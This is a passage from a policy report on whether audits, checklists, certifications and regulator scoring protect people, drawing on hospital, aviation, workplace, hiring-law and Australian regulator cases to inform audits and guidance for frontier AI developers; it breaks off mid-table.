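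Few organisations do only what the rules require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of 40 security professionals, found that 37 worked for organisations that had added protections beyond those they thought the rules required. Only 10 believed that compliance programmes were enough to establish even basic security. The participants were volunteers, and more careful organisations may have been more likely to take part. Still, the extra protections probably make the gaps less dangerous. New York City's security staff rejected two of the problems in the tax standard because they already did more than it required.

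Compliance rules can also discourage such extra work. Under the card standard, auditors must make additional checks if a company has automated monitoring of its wireless networks, so a company can avoid the checks by not installing it. Fines on the electric grid can reach $1 million a day, and a company may have to pay even if it finds and reports its own violation. The grid expert thought this led companies to do the minimum and share less information.

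Penalties can work well in other settings. After 1971, American workplace inspectors had a policy of penalising every violation they found, and Hopkins reports good evidence that accident rates fell. The rules dealt with physical hazards, and the inspectors checked for violations themselves.

### A fairness checklist for AI

Checklists for AI developers have mostly concerned ethics. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). It was meant to help practitioners find and fix unfair treatment of particular groups, as when a hiring system favours applicants of one race or sex. Many earlier checklists had used yes-or-no questions, and few seemed to have involved their intended users.

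In workshops, the practitioners put coloured dots on the items that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams, which directly measured how actionable they found them. Two of the hardest items were asking a wide range of affected people for their views and monitoring a system's fairness after release. The researchers kept both despite their difficulty. They used the ratings to identify where developers needed help, and called for better methods to help teams carry out these items.

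Many practitioners thought a checklist would make it easier to raise concerns. Efforts to make AI fair depended on a few committed people, who risked being seen as troublemakers if they held up a product. One participant said, "I get paid to go fast." An official process could give these people time and authority, as it had for accessibility. At one company, teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but a serious one would now stop a release.

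They also worried that teams would complete the checklist superficially. One expected that any item based on meeting a certain number would be "easy to game". Partly for this reason, the researchers left out numerical thresholds and told teams to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own criteria for fairness. SaferAI's rubric, by contrast, gives developers credit for measurable thresholds. A team can aim for a threshold without making its system fairer, but without one, outsiders can hardly tell whether the team has scrutinised anything.

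The checklist is also lenient when a team finds a harm it cannot fix. In a later version, reproduced in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the team should document why and "consider aborting", but it could do both and still release the product.

In the 2024 study, 13 practitioners adapted the checklist to their own systems. This helped teams agree on what they meant by fairness, but it took a lot of work that employers tended not to recognise or reward. A grader who rates the text of a general checklist as easy to follow would miss this work. Skipping the adaptation can be risky. In an example that Madaio and colleagues cite, a team took a form designed to describe one dataset and reused it for another that seemed similar, but the form lacked sections that turned out to be crucial.

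Neither study measured whether the checklist made any AI system fairer, and both concern discrimination, not the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks address. A large developer could get better evidence by giving a release checklist to some of its product teams a few months before the others. If outside testers then found as many serious flaws in the products of teams with the checklist as in those of teams without it, the checklist would be producing documents without making the products safer.

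### Steps that work and steps that get ticked

Doctors already knew that at least one step on the surgical checklist worked, but many patients were not getting it. In earlier studies, giving antibiotics at the right time had cut surgical wound infections by 33% to 88%. After the eight hospitals introduced the checklist, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%. The checklist reminded staff to give the drugs, and it also led three of the hospitals to move the task from the wards, where delays were common, to the operating room.

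A checklist also has to fit the work. Madaio and colleagues describe how misuse of checklists contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s. Manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or combined several, and so missed critical actions. Researchers later recommended letting airlines customise the lists and having one pilot read out each item while the other confirmed it. Asking users what is practical can therefore make a checklist safer, provided the essential steps are kept.

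None of these studies compared checklists that have these features with otherwise similar ones that lack them, so the features are plausible explanations for success, not proven requirements. But the hospital data show that compliance scores can mislead. One of the eight hospitals took all six measured steps for 94% of its patients both before and after it adopted the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better compliance with those steps cannot explain the drop, though better communication or chance might.

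At another hospital, in a low- or middle-income country, no patients got all six steps before or after the checklist was introduced, because staff rarely or never completed the airway check. But the share who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Complications fell the most at this hospital, yet an auditor who counted only patients who got all six steps would have recorded no improvement.

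## Do audit standards reward what can be checked over what protects?

An audit starts from a standard, which sets out what an organisation should do. The auditor gathers evidence, such as documents, interviews and samples of finished work, and compares it with each requirement. Each match or mismatch is a finding, and the auditor uses the findings to form an overall opinion, for instance that a company's accounts are fair or that a hospital deserves accreditation.

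An auditor can check whether a safety process exists, whether staff follow it, and whether it works. If a hospital requires staff to count sponges before the surgeon closes a wound, the auditor can confirm that the policy exists by reading it. To learn whether staff follow it, the auditor has to watch operations or examine records, and staff may count more carefully while someone watches. To learn whether counting works, the auditor needs years of data on objects left inside patients, ideally from hospitals with other policies as well. The New York hospital whose surgical teams kept leaving sponges inside patients had a counting policy, so it would have passed an audit that checked only whether one existed.

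### Michael Power's argument

In the 1990s Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued that audits change the organisations they cover. According to a summary of this research for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, organisations created and expanded numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable". Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies worked, but tended to focus on measurable outputs and costs.

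In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers neglect a task because nobody pays them for it. Power describes how the organisation itself changes to become easier to audit. Suppose a senior engineer at an AI company can stop a release with one phone call. A phone call leaves little evidence, so before an audit the company might replace this arrangement with a committee that meets monthly and keeps minutes. The auditor can then verify that oversight exists, but stopping a release takes longer. The committee may still be an improvement, since an engineer can resign or give in to pressure.

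A regulator can enforce a duty only if it can show that a company broke it. With a duty to "keep risk acceptable", the regulator and the company can disagree about what is acceptable. With a duty to run a particular test before release, either can check whether the company ran it. If careless companies are also the ones that ignore vague duties, checkable duties could remove a lot of risk.

This reply explains why standards contain checkable duties, but it doesn't show whether those duties protect anyone. If audited organisations were only producing evidence for auditors, they would have about as many deaths and injuries as similar unaudited ones.

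### Hospital accreditation and deaths

American hospitals need either accreditation or a state inspection to be paid by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. About three quarters pay a private organisation, usually the Joint Commission, to accredit them. The Joint Commission's inspectors focus more on a hospital's resources and procedures than on whether its patients do well.

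In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. They used 4.2 million admissions of older patients and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and for each hospital's size, type and region.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
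| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accreditation may be associated with fewer deaths among medical patients, although Lam and colleagues conclude that it is not associated with lower mortality. The difference in their data has a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, which would usually count as statistically significant. It missed only the stricter threshold they had set because they were making four main comparisons. If the difference is real, accredited hospitals had about four fewer deaths per thousand medical patients.

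The hospitals without accreditation also had inspections, so the study compares private audits with state ones. It can't show what would happen with neither.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) came closer to measuring the effect of inspection. It compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a Joint Commission visit with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. The death rate was 7.03% during the visits and 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% during the visits and 6.41% in the other weeks. The hospitals did not know when inspectors would come, and the patients were similar in both periods, so differences between patients are unlikely to explain the result.

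Hospital staff seem to have done something during inspections that protected patients, which counts against the idea that audits produce only paperwork. If they had done the same in the surrounding weeks, about 1,750 more of the 1.46 million patients from those weeks would have survived, with a confidence interval of about 150 to 3,200. But the inspectors saw each hospital at its best and might not return for three years. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections or the other safety measures they examined, so it is unclear what staff did differently.

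Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, reviewed 76 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. After they set aside the weakest, 18 of the 26 studies that measured clinical performance, such as hand hygiene, had favourable results, as did 15 of the 20 that measured patients' outcomes. Among those outcomes, the results were consistently good for length of stay but conflicted for deaths, which weakens the apparent evidence that better procedures lead to better outcomes.

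Studies from other countries conflict too. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation. It compared hospitals with their own past, so better treatment over time may explain the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* had a stronger design because it used a comparison group. It found no significant improvement and a possible rise in hospital deaths.

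In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a reply to Lam and colleagues, Pellegrini (2019) pointed to 135 favourable results among 170 published analyses of accreditation or certification. Pellegrini also argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. That would fairly test whether accreditors do their job, but it would miss any harm their standards don't address.

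### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

Companies can also pay outside certifiers to confirm that they follow a management standard. ISO 9001 covers the quality of products and services, and OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, covers workplace safety. Certifiers check that a company has the required processes, so it can get a certificate without reaching any particular injury rate.

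In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Injury rates declined slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not, so the adopters may have prevented mainly minor injuries. The small improvement is still encouraging, because ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard.

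The safety standard did better in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which combined American certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data. Sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable sites, so the researchers matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification at 211 American manufacturers, especially those with complex and tightly linked operations.

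Spanish results are less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 others, using a national survey of managers. The certified companies averaged 54 minor accidents per thousand employees, against 62 in the others. After the researchers allowed for industry and size, certification explained very little of the variation. Certified companies also averaged 0.59 deaths per thousand employees, against 0.05 in the others.

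That difference probably comes from very few deaths. Every company counts equally in these averages, whatever its size, so a single death at a certified firm with two employees would make up nearly half of the certified companies' average. The survey also can't show whether companies became safer after certification.

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that many companies seek a certificate to improve their image without changing how they work. Certification was most common in the industries with the most accidents, perhaps because companies there need to reassure outsiders, though those companies may also have more reason to want a safety system. The American study followed changes over time, so its estimate is the better guide to what certification does. It suggests that a standard made up of checkable processes can prevent harm, even if some companies adopt it only for show.

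### A harder duty for financial auditors

Auditors also have views on what standards should require of them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the auditors of listed companies. The board at first borrowed many of its standards from the accountants' professional body. In June 2023 it proposed a stronger standard that would have required auditors to look harder for clients' violations of laws and regulations.

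*PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (Ho, 2024) reports that auditors, listed companies and stock exchanges strongly opposed the PCAOB's proposal. They objected partly to its scope, which included accidental as well as deliberate violations and went far beyond fraud in the accounts. Opponents said this would give auditors a legal role outside their field. They also thought the existing rule worked.

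At a November 2024 meeting on a different proposal, board member Christina Ho warned that adopting a series of rules within weeks could overwhelm the process for checking whether regulations justify their costs. Her concern was the pace of rulemaking, not specifically the cost of this proposal.

Only the objection about scope was partly about clarity. The board could have answered it by specifying which laws auditors should consider or when they should call in a lawyer. Clearer drafting would not have satisfied opponents who saw no need for the rule, or removed the cost of the extra work. Auditors and business groups asked the board to drop the proposal or at least consult on a new version, and the US Chamber of Commerce repeatedly urged the board to withdraw it.

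In November 2024 the board's staff published a guide to auditors' existing duties on lawbreaking. Less than a week later, the board announced that it would take no further action on the proposal that year. The guide may have made the existing duties easier to follow, but it did not add the stronger ones in the proposal. In the summer of 2025, *NOCLAR Has Only Been Put on Hold* (Bass, Burke and Polimeni, 2025) still described the proposal as on hold.

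Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the outcome "a total capitulation to the large auditing firms", but the presidential election may also have contributed. The SEC has to approve the board's standards, and Donald Trump's recent victory was expected to bring deregulation. Supporters of the proposal cited an estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. That estimate measures how much fraud auditors and others miss, but not how much more they would have caught under the new rule.

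The board has since proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026). The change would weaken a check on whether auditors' own processes work.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some kinds of hiring software to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most favoured group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

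Anyone can check whether an employer has published this ratio, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 imposes no duties when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under other discrimination laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave many details to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

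The law is also vague about whom it covers. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the tool's output must be the only factor, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. They called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law or decided that the law didn't apply.

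The city's inspectors also had trouble. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review of the law's first two years, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible violations the city had missed. The Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says that the city struggled most when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Applicants most need an inspector's help in these cases.

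As Power would predict, this law produces a number that is easy to audit but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Power's critics could point out that employers were able to avoid even this modest duty because its scope was hard to check. A clearer definition would make the law easier to enforce, and a duty to fix or stop using biased tools would make it more protective. A grader who looked only at actionability would recommend the clearer definition but have no reason to recommend the duty.

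The Comptroller's method is also useful. The state's auditors found out how well the city's process worked by reviewing the companies again, rather than only confirming that the city had carried out its reviews.

### What a certificate for AI management establishes

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. A certificate shows that an outside certifier found the required management processes, such as assigned responsibilities and regular risk assessments, in the part of the organisation it examined. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards of this type govern how an organisation runs its processes overall, and that risk management is only one component. The certificate doesn't establish that a particular model is safe or that the organisation has set a sensible limit on risk.

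The American data on OHSAS 18001 suggest that certifying processes can still be associated with less harm. But workplace injuries are common enough for managers to notice when a process is failing, and AI developers have no comparable count of disasters. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore more likely to help with frequent problems, such as errors in a customer service system, than with rare catastrophes.

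### Company frameworks and international standards

Ziosi and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000 on risk in general and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk. The frameworks and the standards each tend to cover what the other leaves out.

| Topic | Companies' frameworks | International standards |
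|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Name specific dangers, such as biological weapons, but rarely explain how the company would find new ones | Describe a comprehensive search, but do not name the dangers of frontier AI |
| Limits | Set capability thresholds, but rarely justify them or connect them to likelihood and severity | Call for criteria based on likelihood and severity, but leave the level to the organisation |
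| Testing | Rely on tests of the model, but don't make clear what the results imply about risk | Recommend several methods and an estimate of the risk, but rarely describe tests suited to AI |
| Safeguards | List measures such as misuse filters, but rarely say how the company will implement them | Call for a plan, a check that it works and a decision about any remaining risk, but rarely mention safeguards specific to AI |
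| Outside scrutiny | Sometimes include outside testing and incident reports | Rarely include outside testing, and the general standards do not explicitly cover incident reports |

An auditor could use a framework to check whether a company ran its tests and applied the safeguards it had promised. But if the framework doesn't connect its thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm, the auditor has no basis for saying that a model below them is safe enough. An auditor using ISO 31000 could check that the company had chosen and justified a limit on risk, but that limit could be lax. A company might therefore do well in both audits while its models remained dangerous.

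Besides paperwork, the standards call for organisations to evaluate whether their safeguards work and to keep improving the whole system. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards, also ranks safeguards by priority: safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. Like the hospitals' action hierarchy, this ranking favours measures that don't depend on people remembering a warning. An auditor could use it to ask why a developer relied on a usage policy when it could have removed the dangerous ability from the model.

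In aviation, auditors can compare a design with a numerical limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite the rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates because they have long records of how parts fail. An auditor of an AI developer would have no such records.

### Audits of frontier developers

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the strengths of both kinds of document. Companies would explain their thresholds in terms of likelihood and severity, assess risk before and after adding safeguards, and report how they judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. The standards would also specify when a company must bring in outside experts and how involved those experts must be.

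These choices are becoming urgent because six large companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. A developer could pass an audit that covers only documents by writing a good policy. Auditors who must also check results will need access to models and test data, and enough expertise to disagree with the company. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows that outsiders can examine a developer's conclusion about risk as well as its procedures.

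Auditors could borrow methods from the other fields. They could repeat a sample of a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, as the Comptroller's staff repeated the city's reviews, to see whether they got the same answers. They could also try repeatedly to break the safeguards on a model already in public use, at random times the developer doesn't know in advance, which would give it a reason to keep its filters tight. Hospitals performed better while inspectors were in the building, and a developer that knew the date could tighten its filters for just that week.

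Such tests cost more than reading a policy, and developers may object to giving outsiders that much access. The tests would also cover only failures that auditors thought to look for. But a developer could not pass them with documents alone, and a regulator could still write them as clear duties for developers: to give auditors access, let them choose the test dates, and fix what they find before a deadline.

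## What happens when regulated firms judge the rules or the regulator?

The nearest precedents for letting AI developers grade safety guidance come from American aviation and Australia. In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a customer service initiative that treated airlines as customers. In 2014 Australia began to score its regulators largely on how they treated the firms they oversaw. Each country later had a scandal, and official reviewers asked how the regulator had let it happen.

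### Southwest's uninspected planes

In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA responded by requiring airlines to check older 737s regularly for fuselage cracks. On 15 March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA inspector in charge of its maintenance that it had missed some of these checks. FAA rules required the airline to ground the planes at once and the inspector to make sure it did. Instead, the inspector let the planes keep flying and encouraged Southwest to report the lapse through a voluntary disclosure programme, which spares an airline any penalty if it fixes the cause.

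A year later, Calvin Scovel, the transport department's inspector general, gave Congress the details in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008). He reported that Southwest had flown 46 planes without the checks for up to nine months, on more than 60,000 flights carrying about 6 million passengers. It made 1,451 of those flights after telling the FAA about the missed checks. When it inspected the planes, it found cracks in five of them.

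The rule was clear, and Southwest could have followed it, since several of the planes had stopped at airports where staff could have done the checks. A grader would have had good reason to call the rule actionable. But it failed to protect passengers because Southwest had no reliable system for tracking the checks and the FAA did not enforce the rule.

The disclosure programme also required airlines to correct the underlying problem. Southwest said it had counselled its staff on reviewing documents properly and would add one employee to the team. Counselling would count as a weak remedy under the action hierarchy that hospitals use, but the inspector accepted it. Between December 2006 and March 2008, Southwest disclosed eight violations of four safety directives, and the FAA accepted five of the eight into the programme.

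### What investigators blamed

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) mainly blamed weak management controls. A single inspector could accept and close a disclosure without a manager reading it. Southwest's liaison with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the inspector handling Southwest's disclosure and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency. At the time of the disclosure, 21 key inspections of Southwest were at least five years overdue, and FAA headquarters had no effective way of noticing.

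The Office of Inspector General gave the customer service initiative a smaller and less certain role. It said the FAA's definition of its customers "appears" to have had a "pervasively negative, although unintended, impact" on oversight. The initiative defined customers as people and companies that asked the FAA for certificates, other services or information. In practice, these were airlines, repair stations and other businesses, not passengers.

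The initiative grew out of the FAA's attempt to follow ISO 9001, a quality standard that requires organisations to satisfy their customers and to review regularly whether their own processes work. The FAA neglected the reviews. It had last reviewed Southwest's system for following safety directives in 1999, four years before the initiative began, so the initiative can't explain all of the neglect.

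Airlines' opinions did affect some inspectors directly. One of the two inspectors who had reported the problem at Southwest lost oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint. The office's manager said the inspector who had let the planes fly had attributed the complaint to a Southwest representative. Investigators never substantiated the complaint. At Northwest Airlines, FAA managers moved an experienced inspector to office work after the airline complained, although some of that inspector's safety concerns were valid. An airline may complain because an inspector is unfair or because the inspector is finding real problems, and the FAA's managers did not reliably tell the two apart.

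### The case for the FAA's approach

A panel appointed by the transport secretary took a kinder view of the initiative. Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues (2008), in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*, described it as a way for airlines to appeal against decisions they thought unfair or inconsistent. Most airlines had seldom or never used it. The panel thought the FAA had named it badly but should keep an appeals procedure.

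If so few airlines appealed, the procedure itself probably did little harm, though staff may have inferred from its name that they should please the airlines. Linda Goodrich, vice-president of the inspectors' union, told FlightGlobal that executives had wanted field managers to keep airlines happy, but a union has its own reasons to say this. The panel met more than 400 FAA employees and found them firmly committed to safety.

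Stimpson and colleagues also found that airline officials often called people who preferred enforcement to collaboration "rogue inspectors", and that FAA managers sometimes did too. At one major airline, a single inspector reportedly started most of the enforcement actions. If airlines had scored inspectors, that person would probably have scored lowest, whether or not the actions were justified.

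The panel wanted to keep voluntary disclosure as well. Fatal crashes had become so rare that the FAA had to learn from smaller failures, and often only the people involved knew about those. The problem was that the FAA hadn't followed the programme's rules, which were already stricter than those of most similar federal programmes. AI regulators may need the same kind of cooperation, because a developer's staff will see most near misses before anyone else.

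However, the panel warned against using the number of disclosures to measure an airline's performance, because that number depends on both how many problems the airline has and what share it reports. An airline with 100 problems that reports 90% of them makes 90 disclosures, the same as one with 900 problems that reports 10%. Grading AI developers by the number of incidents they report would have the same flaw.

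### What changed at the FAA

From May 2008, a manager had to sign off on each disclosure. The FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million, and began writing a rule that would make former inspectors wait two years after leaving before representing an airline they had overseen. Randy Babbitt, a member of the review panel, became head of the FAA in 2009. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA then removed references to airlines as customers from its policy documents. AviationPros' *FAA Says Airlines Are No Longer its 'Customers'* describes a new office for safety and whistleblower complaints.

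The inspector general recommended that the FAA rotate its supervisory inspectors so that they didn't grow too close to one airline. The FAA objected that it would have to move families around the country, which would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone and $129.3 million for all flight inspectors. The inspector general accepted that cost was a problem but asked for another way to achieve the same purpose. Stimpson and colleagues suggested having an outside team review any office whose managers had stayed for more than a set number of years. This is a sensible way to handle a complaint that guidance is unworkable, because it changes the method but keeps the safety goal.

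The panel handled airlines' complaints about the rules in a similar way. In April 2008, after the FAA had begun checking every airline's compliance with safety directives, American Airlines grounded more than 350 planes and cancelled 3,100 flights. Many people thought the FAA had overreacted. The panel said that inspectors must keep the power to ground a plane that breaks a directive, without first proving that the plane is dangerous. But it supported work to make directives clearer, and recommended that FAA offices check an airline's progress before the deadline if the airline asked. These changes would make directives easier to follow while protecting passengers just as well.

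The problem continued after the FAA dropped the word "customer." AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that investigators substantiated many whistleblower allegations about the office that oversees Southwest, including intimidation of inspectors and interference by senior FAA leaders between 2018 and 2020. In 2008, the panel had pointed to a more lasting cause when it noted that most FAA airline inspectors work full-time on one airline, often for many years.

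### Australia's six indicators

Australia used firms' experience more systematically. The Australian Government's *Regulator Performance Framework* (2014) scored every national regulator on the same six indicators, as part of a campaign to cut the cost of regulation by at least A$1 billion a year.

| Indicator | Concerns firms' experience? | Measures harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators do not unnecessarily impede firms' efficient operation | Yes | No |
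| Communication with firms is clear, targeted and effective | Yes | No |
| Actions are proportionate to the risk | Partly | No, but it takes risk into account |
| Compliance checks are streamlined and coordinated | Yes | No |
| Regulators are open and transparent with firms | Yes | No |
| Regulators help to improve the regulatory framework | Partly | No |

Four of the six indicators mainly concern how firms experience regulation, and none measures how much harm a regulator prevents. The indicator on proportionate action comes closest, because its guidance calls for closer monitoring where the risk or the consequences of a violation are high. But PM&C's *Regulator best practice principles and new arrangements for performance reporting* (2020), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, gives examples of evidence like published risk policies and staff training, all of which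 a regulator could produce and still miss a dangerous firm.

Firms also helped to decide the scores. Regulators assessed themselves every year, and a council or other group of stakeholders then validated the result. An outside panel, normally including a member from the regulated industry, would also review some regulators. The framework suggested surveys of businesses as one source of evidence.

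Its designers could reasonably say that they never meant it to cover everything. ASIC (2019), the regulator of companies and financial services, explained that the framework assessed only how far a regulator minimised the burden on firms. The Productivity Commission's *Regulator Audit Framework*, on which the government based its own, likewise dealt with compliance costs and complemented a separate framework from the national audit office. A partial measure does no harm if a measure of how well the regulator protects the public gets as much attention. But the government required every regulator to report on these six indicators each year, and the Business Council of Australia's *Improve Regulator Performance to Lift Growth and Jobs* (2014) welcomed them as "a powerful incentive".

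### Sheep on the Awassi Express

The Department of Agriculture assessed itself under the framework while both promoting farm exports and regulating the treatment of exported animals. In April 2018, television viewers saw footage of sheep dying on voyages to the Middle East in 2017. Conditions on one ship, the Awassi Express, were among the worst.

The government asked Philip Moss to investigate. According to his *Review of the Regulatory Capability and Culture of the Department of Agriculture* (Moss, 2018), the department relied on reports from exporters and from vets the exporters employed. Some vets who had reported poor conditions said the exporter would not hire them again. The department also measured animal welfare mainly by deaths. A death rate of 2% among the sheep on a voyage triggered a review, so animals could suffer badly without prompting one.

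Moss concluded that the department's focus on trade and deregulation appeared to have damaged its culture as a regulator, but did not blame the performance framework. The department had closed its 21-person Animal Welfare Branch in December 2013, ten months before the framework appeared. Wider deregulation policy is therefore a more likely cause of the damage than the framework's six indicators.

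Still, the framework did not expose the problem. In its 2016–17 self-assessment, the department mentioned that reviews of the voyages were under way and deferred the subject to the following year's report. An animal welfare indicator would at least have made the problem harder to leave out.

Parts of the export industry wanted the department to punish the worst performers. Some exporters told Moss that it demanded too much paperwork for no apparent benefit, and one said that it responded to violations by asking for more documents instead of dealing with what was happening in practice. Firms with good records can be useful judges of rules because they know which ones their careless competitors ignore.

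After the scandal, the government put independent observers on ships, reduced the number of sheep they could carry, and lowered the death rate that exporters had to report from 2% to 1%. The Department of Agriculture rated itself a "regulator in transition" for 2017–18. A year later, in its *Regulator Performance Framework 2018-19 self-assessment for Agriculture*, it rated itself a "sound regulator". It based the new rating on its reforms and performance measures, so the improvement may be real, but both ratings were self-assessments.

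### What replaced the framework

By 2020 officials were asking what a "risk-based approach" was supposed to achieve and how to reconcile a light touch with public demands for closer scrutiny. The Australian Banking Association (2021) was also dissatisfied, saying that the framework no longer consistently improved regulators' performance or produced meaningful information about it. The banks were still concerned about costs, and pointed out that spending on reporting and compliance for two financial regulators had risen by nearly 60% between 2008 and 2016.

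In July 2021 the government replaced the six indicators with three principles. Under these principles, listed in the Australian Government's *Resource Management Guide*, regulators should keep improving and build trust, base their work on risk and data, and collaborate and engage. The new principles focus less on firms' costs, but they are also vaguer. Regulators now report on them under the general law on public bodies' performance. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*, the rules under that law call for measures of effectiveness "where appropriate".

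Ministers are also supposed to tell each regulator what they expect of it, and the regulator is supposed to publish a reply. These documents could state what harm the regulator should prevent. But they are not mandatory, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Ministerial Statements of Expectations and Responding Statements of Intent* (2025), which recommends that the finance department do more to get them written and kept up to date.

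Australia went further by having a separate body, the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority, review how effective and capable its financial regulators are. The Authority's *Financial System and Regulator Metrics Framework* (2023) proposed lasting measures for tracking both. Firms can still say how burdensome a regulator is, but the Authority assesses whether the regulator is effective.

### Two demands in the EU's Code of Practice

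AI developers have influenced guidance mainly by commenting on drafts. Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, publishing three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. Developers, academics and civil society groups all commented. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, and they could object to the code's demands but did not score them.

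The first draft required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, alongside dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Industry groups wanted the list limited to dangers that arise specifically from the most capable models. The March 2025 draft required developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider.

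Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that this made protection of fundamental rights optional. The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks but also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Developers therefore have more to do than under the March draft, and more discretion over what counts as a systemic risk.

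Another demand was outside evaluation before release. Technology companies objected that compulsory outside testing went beyond the AI Act, while many safety researchers and civil society groups wanted it because developers have a stake in the results of their own tests. The final Code keeps the demand but exempts developers whose model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, as well as developers that have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

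The exception for failed searches addresses a real problem, since few organisations can test these models. But it could become a loophole if developers offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The EU's AI Office could check for this by asking evaluators why they turned the work down.

### Comments on NIST's misuse guidance

NIST took comments on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance on preventing people from using AI models to cause serious harm. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a revised one in January 2025. Supporters of open models objected that the first draft suited companies that run models on their own servers. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot monitor everyone who uses them or take them back.

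The revised draft gave more attention to open models and added detailed advice on running evaluations and on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the extra harm a model makes possible compared with tools people already have.

| Change | Effect on clarity and ease | Likely effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
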